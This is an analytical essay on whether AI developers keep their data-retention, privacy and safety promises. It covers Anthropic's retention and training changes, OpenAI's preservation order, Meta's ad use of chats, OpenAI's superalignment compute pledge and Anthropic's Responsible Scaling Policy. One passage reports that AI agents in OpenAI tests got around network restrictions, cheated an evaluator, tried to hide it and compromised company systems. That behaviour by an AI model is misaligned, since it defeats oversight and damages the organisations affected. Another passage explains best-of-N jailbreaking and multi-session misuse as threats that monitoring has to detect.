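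Anthropic changed its policies on training data and data retention on 28 August 2025. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) asked people on the Free, Pro and Max plans to decide whether the company could train on their chats and coding sessions. Anthropic would keep data for five years if they agreed and for 30 days, as before, if they refused. Existing users had to choose by a deadline to keep using Claude. Goldfarb's *Updates to Anthropic's Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), a law firm's notice to clients, gave that deadline as 28 September, but Anthropic's page now gives 8 October, so the company seems to have extended it by ten days.

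The pop-up made it easier to agree to training than to decline. ICAI describes a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller switch, labeled "Help improve Claude", that was already on. Anyone who clicked the button without noticing the switch agreed to training.

This probably does not amount to explicit permission. Users did click a button, and Anthropic told them what it was for. But because the switch was on by default, some of those who clicked may have been in a hurry rather than agreeing, and "explicit" would normally exclude them. Anthropic could have set the switch to off by default or made people choose between two equal buttons, though it would presumably have collected much less data.

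Anthropic was more careful with old conversations, applying its new terms only to new or resumed chats. Someone who reopened a March 2025 conversation in November to ask one more question would bring it under the new terms, probably without thinking about it. Users could also keep a conversation out of future training by deleting it. Anthropic may have excluded untouched old chats partly because of the FTC's 2024 warning to AI companies.

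The change did not apply to Claude for Work, the government and education versions, or companies using Claude through its API, which lets other software send requests to the model. It did apply to Pro and Max subscribers, even though they also pay. A lawyer who used Claude for Work at the office and a personal account at home would have only her home chats used for training, unless she turned off the setting. Business customers had commercial contracts with Anthropic, while consumers had accepted terms that Anthropic could change for all of them at once.

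Anthropic's two main reasons were that real conversations would help it detect scams and abuse without flagging harmless chats, and would make later models better at coding, analysis and reasoning. It added that it filters or obscures sensitive data and does not sell users' data to third parties. Both benefits are plausible, but real conversations would have offered them in 2024 too, and Anthropic did not explain what had changed since then. The history looks like another case of time inconsistency.

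Critics objected mainly to the opt-out default and the five-year retention period. EMARKETER called the change a sharp break with Anthropic's earlier practice of deleting chats within 30 days, and said it put the burden of opting out on users. Some Reddit users said they were reconsidering Anthropic. Anthropic extended the deadline but made no other concessions, and the change did no visible lasting damage to its popularity. Claude's downloads rose sharply the following February, when Anthropic was advertising a different promise.

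The earlier promise may still have had some effect. Anthropic asked for permission, kept a 30-day retention option for people who refused, and left dormant chats alone, all of which fit what it had said in 2024. It might have skipped some of these steps if it had promised nothing. But the risk of regulatory trouble could also explain these choices, and no public evidence shows which mattered more.

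### A stronger promise to businesses

Some business customers had zero data retention (ZDR) agreements in addition to the default settings. Under ZDR, an AI provider agrees not to store a customer's prompts and outputs. A hospital or bank may need this agreement before it can send patients' or clients' information to an outside company.

Anthropic's version had limits from the start. Anthropic offered it to some API customers, subject to approval, and reserved the right to store data "where needed to comply with law or combat misuse". It also kept the results of its safety classifiers, programs that label requests as harmful or harmless. Files that customers uploaded through one feature stayed on Anthropic's systems until the customer deleted them.

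On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to approved partners. According to its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, Anthropic would keep all prompts and outputs from these models for 30 days on every platform. This affected only organizations with zero-data-retention agreements, because Anthropic already stored everyone else's conversations. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned companies that the requirement overrode the zero-retention agreements they had negotiated.

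In its defense, Anthropic could reasonably point out that the rule did not apply to past prompts and that customers kept zero data retention (ZDR) on older models. Nothing changed for an organization that took no action, since it had to turn on storage before it could use the new models. Anthropic had also reserved an exception for combating misuse.

That exception is a weak basis for what Anthropic did, though. A customer reading it would expect Anthropic to store a suspicious request, not every request for a month in case a pattern emerged. ZDR on older models only also becomes less useful with each new release, because a customer who insisted on the original arrangement would fall further behind its competitors. By November, Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the list of models under the storage rule, had grown to include Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

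### Why Anthropic said it needed the data

Under zero data retention (ZDR), an automated check can examine one request and the model's reply, but the text is not kept afterward. This works badly against an attacker who spreads a task over many requests. Anthropic's example is best-of-N jailbreaking, where someone sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. The attack is plain when the versions are viewed together, though any one of them may look like just an odd question.

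OpenAI made the same point from the other side of the dispute. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described a person who asks two questions that are not alarming alone, one about a weakness in a company's software and another, in a separate conversation, about remote access.

Attackers can use stolen passwords and access keys to send requests from a legitimate customer's account, which is a reason to monitor even the accounts of banks and insurers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the misuse the company had seen involved credentials taken from businesses. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation from Anthropic's September threat report that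 targeted about 50 organizations, in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. This supports the claim that some attacks span many sessions, but it doesn't show that attackers commonly used the accounts of customers with zero data retention.

With the systems it had in June, Anthropic therefore couldn't fully honor both its agreement not to keep what certain customers typed and its commitment to catch people who misused its strongest models. It chose monitoring, but did not change its position on training. In September, it wrote that it "has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and never will."

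Anthropic has since loosened its written limits on who can read the stored data. In June, it wrote that its employees could open a conversation only if it had been flagged for "potential serious harm" or the customer had asked in writing. The current version of the same page, *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, lists flagging for "potential harm" as an example of what can lead to human review. Anthropic also used to say that only a safety investigation or a legal duty would extend storage past 30 days, but now a flag from its automated systems is enough. It also removed a statement that the reviewers' software prevents copying and downloading.

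The newer wording may just describe Anthropic's existing practice more accurately. In June, Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* had already reported that Anthropic could keep flagged content for up to two years. Either way, customers who relied on the June page were relying on text that Anthropic could edit.

### Customers push back

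Within a day, Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the storage rule, according to a Verge report that Reuters relayed on 10 June. Windows Central said the worry was that employees might paste in customer data or company secrets, and that if Anthropic's systems flagged the text, people at a rival company might read it during an investigation.

*Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying in June that its data retention requirement "carries real costs" with customers. Anthropic called the storage essential, but in a risk report published in August it predicted that the decision would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow".

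Its main competitor, OpenAI, didn't follow. On 19 August, the company previewed a system called Private Safety Processing in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Automated checks would look for patterns across conversations that stay on the customer's own infrastructure, and OpenAI would receive only a short signal naming the type of activity and its severity. OpenAI said the system would let it continue offering zero data retention, except for images that might show child sexual abuse, which it keeps for review and legally required reports.

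OpenAI's decision to keep offering zero data retention in August 2026 is weak evidence on whether its privacy promises bind it, because the offer was also a good way to win customers from Anthropic. The offer also excluded everyone on OpenAI's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans.

According to The Stack, Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, appeared the next day to confirm reports that Anthropic was building something similar. Anthropic announced it on 1 September as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). EFS would let business customers store the data in their own cloud accounts. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ZDR. The reversal had taken 12 weeks. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* called the June rule an "unforced error", given that OpenAI and other rivals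 had kept ZDR.

OpenAI's announcement probably did not cause the new design, since Anthropic could hardly have built it in under two weeks. Popular AI, citing a Reuters report, says Anthropic had been developing the system for months with more than 100 customers. Anthropic says its discussions included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system.

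The temporary return of zero data retention is harder to explain on technical grounds. Anthropic had called data storage essential for detecting sophisticated attacks, yet in September it let some customers go without it before the replacement existed. Anthropic may have judged that carefully chosen banks and manufacturers posed little risk for a few months, but it could have made that judgment in June. More likely, it changed the policy because it was losing business or expected to. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that the company gets most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

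### What the business customers got back

According to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026), EFS opened to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November. The customer keeps its prompts and Claude's replies in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons or traffic from a stolen account. When they find something, they create a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or replies. The customer's security team then looks up the original conversations, decides what happened and reports back to Anthropic.

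Pogorelec reports that no employee of Anthropic or the cloud provider can review the conversations, and that Anthropic does not train models or classifiers on them. For customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, the cloud provider runs the safeguards instead. Support for Microsoft's equivalent was still to come. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but customers pay their cloud provider for the storage.

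Anthropic describes EFS as combining the privacy of ZDR with monitoring. That is fair in a literal sense, because its ZDR arrangement had always been a promise that Anthropic itself would not store the data. But customers could previously ensure that no copy existed anywhere, and EFS requires them to keep one. Popular AI draws this distinction and concludes that custody is not the same as zero retention. A thief who breaks into the customer's cloud account can steal that copy, and the customer's opponents in a lawsuit can request it.

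Customers also have to trust that the automated systems do only what Anthropic says they do, and that trust depends on technical proof as much as on promises. Still, most of those who helped design EFS seem to have cared more about controlling the data than about whether it was kept at all. Anthropic reports that many regulated companies objected most to having another outside firm hold their data and to strangers reviewing privileged or confidential material.

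Under the June rule, Anthropic or a cloud provider still stores data from its strongest models for at least 30 days by default. Only organizations that have received a notice of eligibility can use those models with zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic offers that option for "a limited time" and for a customer's own internal applications, though makers of some products built on Claude can extend it to their business customers. Anthropic also says that it "may modify or withdraw" the arrangement, which is a broader exit clause than the one in the ZDR promise it replaced.

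### A court overrides OpenAI's promise to delete

A court can also prevent a company from deleting data as promised. OpenAI had told ChatGPT users that it would erase deleted conversations within 30 days, unless it had to keep them for legal or security reasons. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve all ChatGPT output that it would otherwise delete. The order came in The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. The newspaper wanted to look for conversations in which ChatGPT had reproduced its articles, and it feared that deletion would destroy the evidence.

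The preservation order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, along with API customers who didn't have zero data retention. Someone who deleted a 2024 ChatGPT conversation in June 2025 would reasonably have expected it to be gone by July, but OpenAI had to keep it. OpenAI objected that this conflicted with its privacy commitments and asked the court to lift the order. A district judge refused in June. The duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI returned to its usual deletion schedule. It still had to keep what it had saved under the order.

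OpenAI did not break its promise, because it had reserved an exception for legal obligations. Few users would have guessed that a copyright dispute they had no part in could trigger the exception. OpenAI's resistance is some evidence that it took the promise seriously, but as the defendant, it also had its own reasons to avoid preserving evidence for the other side.

The preservation order did not affect customers with zero data retention (ZDR), because there was nothing to preserve. A promise to delete data later gives less protection than an arrangement never to store it, because a court can order the company to suspend deletion. This applies to every company that stores chats for 30 days, including Anthropic.

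In November 2025, Wang also ordered OpenAI to give the newspaper's side a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld that order in January 2026. The sample came from ordinary stored logs, so the order also affected people who had deleted nothing.

### Meta uses AI chats to choose ads

Meta announced on 1 October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to select the posts and ads they see on Facebook, Instagram and its other apps. Its example was a person who chats about hiking and later sees ads for hiking boots. It began notifying users on 7 October and made the change on 16 December.

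Users could adjust their general ad settings, but they could opt out of this use of their chats only by avoiding the assistant. Meta said it would not base ads on conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. Meta initially excluded the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea, which suggests that privacy law influenced the plan more than anything the company had told its users.

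Meta had never promised to keep AI chats out of its ad business. Its closest pledge, made in June 2025, was not to use personal messages to target ads on WhatsApp. That pledge did not cover messages to an AI assistant, although these can be at least as personal, and someone typing to the assistant inside WhatsApp could easily miss the difference.

Anthropic's consumer change came five weeks before Meta's announcement. Anthropic had made an earlier promise and let people opt out, while Meta had made no such promise and offered no opt-out. This difference is in the direction one would expect if promises have some effect, but two companies are too few to show that they do, particularly as Meta depends on advertising and Anthropic does not.

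### Who managed to change the company's mind

| | OpenAI, May 2025 | Anthropic, August 2025 | Meta, December 2025 | Anthropic, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had a promise | ChatGPT users and ordinary API customers | Consumers | Nobody | Businesses with ZDR |
| What changed | Storage | Training and storage | Use for ads | Storage |
| Older data | Included chats from before the order if users deleted them later | Excluded unless users reopened the chat | Change applied from 16 December | Excluded |
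| Default | Storage, with no way to refuse | Training, unless users turned it off | Use for ads, with no separate way to refuse | Storage, for anyone using the strongest models |
| Retreat | Court ended the duty for new chats after about four months | Ten more days to decide | None | Partial, after 12 weeks |

Only the businesses won a substantial change from the company itself. They had advantages that consumers lack: their lawyers had read the agreements and immediately noticed the difference, many could keep using an older Claude model or move work to OpenAI, and losing even a few of the largest would have hurt Anthropic. In the earlier formula, both the chance of notice and the cost of lost customers were high.

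Zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers also had a stronger complaint than consumers. In 2025, Anthropic let consumers refuse training and keep the 30-day storage period, so they could avoid most of the change in a few seconds. In June 2026, it gave ZDR customers no way to use the new models on the old terms, and some of them had legal duties that made storage by Anthropic difficult or impossible. A bank that protested may have been objecting to a bigger loss as well as using its greater power. More consumers might have left if Anthropic had removed their option to refuse.

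The businesses' win did not improve consumers' position. PYMNTS reports that the June policy continued to apply to subscribers outside the enterprise plans, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers zero data retention on its consumer plans. Anthropic's pledge that it "never will" train without explicit permission applies only to enterprise data. Its consumers have the switch in their settings, which Anthropic could remove.

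## Public safety promises by AI developers

Almost nobody outside an AI company can see whether it keeps a safety promise, whereas a business that had negotiated zero data retention could at least tell when Anthropic changed the terms.

Suppose Harbor's owner promises not to release any model that could help someone build a biological weapon until it has safeguards to prevent this. If the owner releases the model without them, subscribers get much the same assistant as before, perhaps slightly more obliging. The people who might die in an attack are mostly not subscribers, so they can't respond by cancelling. In the earlier formula, q is low because customers seldom notice the breach, and L is low because those who do notice have lost little themselves. A can be far larger than the revenue from ads, since a company that holds back its best model may lose business everywhere.

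Safety failures can be hard for customers to see. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it between May and July 2026. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ChatGPT users would have had no way of knowing this at the time.

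The value of a safety promise also depends more on what rivals do than the value of an ad promise does. If an attacker can get help from any of five assistants, Harbor's safeguards do little good until the other four have them too. But Harbor can reduce the risk of its own model escaping its control by holding back, whatever its rivals do. A company that cites its rivals as a reason to drop a safety promise therefore has a better case if the promise concerns misuse than if it concerns losing control of its own model.

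Developers make many of these promises to governments, researchers and their own staff as well as to consumers, so some are only partly marketing pledges. The promises still help sell products to people who want a careful supplier.

### How companies scored on their White House commitments

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. These included letting outsiders test models for dangers and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which a thief could copy and run. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which is still the most systematic evidence on whether AI companies keep their safety promises.

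The study split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats, and looked for evidence in what each company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole group settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which had signed up only in July 2024, came last with 13%.

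Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results, but only the lower figure fits its other findings. With three indicators, the 16 companies could earn at most 48 points in total. The five that scored above zero earned at most two points each, so the average cannot exceed 10 out of 48, or about 21%.

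A company that fully complied but published nothing would score zero. This matters most for security, because describing defenses in detail may help a thief get past them. The 17% therefore reflects how little companies disclosed about protecting their weights, and their actual protection may be better.

Other scores are probably too generous. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-made audio and images, partly because those that make no such models got full marks automatically. Meta's partnerships with child safety groups earned it the point for protecting children, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

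The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. All 16 companies met the indicator for reporting what their models can do, but any company would want to advertise that anyway. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to the commitments. Von Stein found the same problem with treaties.

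A newer and harsher assessment, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), rates the AI labs' voluntary commitments, including the White House set and the companies' own safety policies, as "failing" on four of six dimensions of governance and "strained" on the other two. The labs define the risks, choose the tests and revise the promises on their own, and they don't have to justify their safety decisions to any outside body. The assessment also argues that competition weakens the promises, because rivals can undercut a company that spends more on safety. These criticisms mostly concern how the promises are designed, so they explain why a company could easily break one but don't show how often companies do.

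### OpenAI's 20% of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced the Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people. The company promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the team's work. Few safety promises contain a number, so this one should have been easier to check than most.

The following May, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had never kept the promise, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, which OpenAI had by then disbanded. According to Quartz's summary of the same reporting, OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for the chips used to train and run AI models, and the team's share of computing power never came close to 20%. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz.

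OpenAI promised its safety team a fifth of the computing power it had in July 2023, for use over four years, but many people took this to mean a fifth of all its computing power from then on. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units that summer and 400 a year later. The promised 20 units would then be 5% of the total. If the team spread them evenly over four years, it would use five units a year, or just over 1% of the total. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, a brief summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's real share at 1% to 2%. If the promise is read narrowly, as 20 units spread over four years, even a share that small might not break it.

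But a company that meant to honor even the narrow version of the pledge would have had little reason to keep refusing the team's requests. After disbanding the team, OpenAI could have continued devoting the promised amount to similar research elsewhere in the company, though outsiders could not have checked.

The public learned about the shortfall from people inside OpenAI. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that May and wrote of a long disagreement with OpenAI's leaders over the company's "core priorities", according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. When a company breaks a safety promise, its employees can apply some of the pressure that customers apply when it breaks a promise about ads. They can see the breach, some joined because of the promise, and competitors are eager to hire them. At OpenAI, that pressure made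 the failure public but did not get the team its chips.

### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google's employees had more success, at least for a while. In 2018, thousands of them protested Project Maven, in which Google's AI helped the Pentagon analyze drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June it published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons, as well as surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

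In October 2018, Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said that it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles, and that it lacked certifications for parts of the work. The withdrawal is some evidence that the principles were binding, but Google might have withdrawn anyway because of the missing certifications.

On 4 February 2025, Google removed its list of AI applications it would not build, after six years and eight months. In a blog post explaining the new principles, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but no longer names weapons or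 surveillance as things it won't build.

### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon

A year later, Anthropic came under direct pressure to drop similar limits. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

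On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep adversaries from sabotaging military systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the law had not caught up with AI surveillance. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Amodei accepted that autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defense, but said current AI was too unreliable to select and attack targets without human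 involvement.

On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

The Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year, which is about 0.2% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its mid-2026 pace. Anthropic told the court it feared the designation would cost it at least half its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and billions of dollars of its 2026 revenue. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with worries, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

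Amodei refused after hearing Hegseth's threats and before any court had stepped in. Among the AI companies' safety promises, this is the clearest case of a company knowingly accepting a large risk to keep its position. A judge suspended the measures in March, and Anthropic avoided the worst outcome, still taking in $11.6 billion in the second quarter.

It is less clear how much the limits protected anyone. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. If that was true, the two sides were mainly arguing over who should have the final say. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing its limits and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. The Pentagon could also turn to other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within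 hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. It reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo quoted in the court's order.

### What the courts have decided

The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August, the California court ruled for the company on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a chance to respond first.

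On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a case about the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to prevent it from performing national security work. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in Defense Department work.

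On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Anthropic's October share filing warns of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, as quoted in Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

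### Did publicity hold Anthropic to its position?

Anthropic's position was firm before the dispute became public. Amodei had been discussing the two limits with Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of the talks, since 4 December 2025, and newspapers began covering the disagreement in January. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which suggests that Anthropic was prepared to lose the contract.

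Anthropic had also turned down money before over national security. Amodei said in his statement that the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. All this makes it likely that Anthropic would have refused even if it had said nothing in public.

Publicity still made it harder for Anthropic to back down. In January, Amodei published an essay calling for a "hard line" against abuses of AI by democracies, and in February he gave an interview to The New York Times on the same subject. If Anthropic had given in on 27 February, it would have contradicted its chief executive's statement of the day before, which its customers and staff could read. But it had not ruled out every compromise. The two sides kept exchanging drafts, and on 4 March Michael wrote that they were "very close".

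Anthropic's public statements also seem to have worsened the consequences of its refusal. The California court found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and that the company's contract position alone would not have led to the same measures. If so, Anthropic might have lost little more than the contract by refusing quietly. The government denies this and says it would have judged the risk the same without the public statements. The appeals court, deciding under a different law, accepted that the Pentagon's fears about Claude were reasonable.

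Anthropic also benefited from the attention, including Claude's rise to the top of the App Store, though the company could hardly have counted on that when it refused.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

On 24 February, the same day Hegseth issued his ultimatum, Anthropic published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for managing catastrophic risks. The new version dropped a promise that had been in the policy from the start.

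The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. For example, if a model could help someone make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to add stronger protections against misuse and theft. The policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind.

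Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this system. Williams and Freund call it the policy's most significant update in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research group GovAI. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company now publishes safety goals it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared". It also promises to report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

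In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) admits that the new goals are not "hard commitments" but never uses the word "pause". Readers who didn't know the old policy could read the whole announcement without realizing what the company had given up.

Anthropic first explains that danger is hard to measure. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't easily show that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't prove that the risk is high. Laboratory studies take longer, and more powerful models come out before they finish. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing one of its thresholds would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the results were too ambiguous to do so.

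The company also says that the US government has put competitiveness ahead of safety, and that no company could meet some of the strictest requirements alone. It cites a report by the research organization RAND, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic says the old policy changed its behavior. To comply, it developed better classifiers to block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons, and it activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025. It might have done some of this anyway for fear of bad publicity or lawsuits. Anthropic says these measures were manageable, and it rewrote the policy before reaching the levels where it expected safeguards to become much harder. The old policy may therefore have been binding while compliance was manageable,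 but Anthropic's willingness to pause was never tested.

### When a company may change a safety promise

Critics say that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, so a company that removes the promise as that moment approaches was only ever promising to pause when pausing would do it little harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some have concluded that no AI lab's safety commitments are worth anything. Mowshowitz also asks why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

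Anthropic's defenders answer that keeping the old promise could have made the world less safe, because if Anthropic paused and others didn't, it would lose customers, researchers and influence while less careful companies released similar models anyway. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". A strict promise can also tempt a company to weaken the standard while keeping the wording. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent.

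The defense is reasonable, but it is weaker as a claim that the facts changed. Anthropic says it recognized from the start that one company would probably find some of the later safeguards difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and it hoped governments would be coordinating the work by then. Slow governments and fast competitors were therefore a known risk in 2023, and Anthropic could have made its promise depend on what they did. The promise would have sounded less impressive, but people relying on it would have known when it might lapse. Anthropic added an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors" to the policy in February and kept it in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. A joint promise among rivals might address the same worry better.

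Despite the argument about competitors, Anthropic refused the Pentagon that same week, even after Hegseth told the company that other suppliers raised no such concerns. Part of the difference is probably that losing military business would hurt Anthropic, while a long pause could destroy it. Giving in to Hegseth would also have looked like surrender, whereas Anthropic could present the rewrite of its own policy as a lesson from experience.

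Anthropic at least announced the change before any model had clearly triggered a pause, and it published its reasons at length. But outsiders could have had more say. According to *Who Can Say No?*, Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct for its models on 14 September and opened it to six weeks of public comment. If a company did this before weakening a safety promise, critics could object while the promise was still in force. State laws now require large developers to publish their safety frameworks, but the companies still largely decide what those frameworks promise.

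*Who Can Say No?* reports that in September 2026, after writing that the industry must improve its most advanced models more slowly, Amodei also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like that of its employees. These evaluators could notice failures that customers never see, which would make broken promises easier to detect. But unless Anthropic gives someone else the power to enforce that access, the company could withdraw it, as it withdrew the promise to pause.

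## How consumer protection agencies treat broken promises

The FTC can act against a company that breaks a promise even if no customer leaves or sues. It enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A broken marketing pledge may be deceptive, unfair, both or neither, and this can differ between groups of customers.

### Deception and unfairness

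In a policy statement sent to Congress, the FTC (1983) defined deception as a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and that is material, meaning it is likely to affect what people choose or do. The agency presumes that express claims are material because a company is unlikely to advertise something it thinks customers don't care about. If Harbor's website promises no ads, its owner could not easily argue that the promise didn't matter to customers.

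The FTC judges a claim by its overall impression, so a qualification further down the page may not correct a misleading headline. If reasonable consumers could read a claim in two ways and one is false, the seller is liable for the false reading. But the agency generally doesn't pursue puffery, so it probably wouldn't act against OpenAI's statement that it puts user trust ahead of revenue.

The rule about double meanings works against a company that relies on a vague exit clause. Anthropic's Super Bowl slogan had no exit clause, but the company also wrote a line about revisiting "this approach". If it introduced ads and cited that line, the FTC could answer that many readers reasonably took the phrase to mean discounts and pricing.

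A practice can be unfair even if the company made no false statement. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* (2018), the FTC must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. This test is useful when a company made a promise honestly and later changed its mind, because such a promise is hard to call false when the company made it. An honest promise could still be deceptive, however, because the 1983 statement lists "failure to perform promised services" among practices that have counted as deceptive.

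### New users and monthly subscribers

Suppose Harbor, which its owner has always sold as ad-free, starts showing ads on 1 June. If the website still carries the no-ads promise on 2 June, people who sign up that day have read a false statement. A notice during registration may come too late, because the FTC holds that a deceptive first contact can break the law even if the buyer later learns the truth. If the owner removes the promise in May and announces the ads clearly, people who join in June have no complaint.

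Calling the ads "sponsored suggestions" probably wouldn't let Harbor's owner keep the slogan. Sheppard Mullin's *Eleventh Circuit Affirms FTC Injunction Requiring Express Informed Consent for Fees* describes a case in which the FTC accused a payments company of misrepresenting the discounts on its fuel cards and charging unauthorized fees. According to GALA's *FTC Wins Eleventh Circuit Ruling Over Hidden Fees and Deceptive Marketing*, the appeals court looked at how the charges worked in practice and how the company described them internally, and gave little weight to formal labels. By the same reasoning, a paid placement in Harbor is an ad whatever the owner calls it.

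Monthly subscribers who joined before June did rely on the promise, but they can avoid the injury by canceling before the next payment, unless leaving is difficult. In its February 2024 warning about changed privacy terms, the FTC observed that switching between digital services can be hard, and that people may have no recourse once a company has lured them with a promise and then backed out. A subscriber with two years of saved conversations therefore has a better argument than one who joined in April. A court might still find that argument weak, because seeing ads is a mild injury and the owner could argue that the ads fund a better free version.

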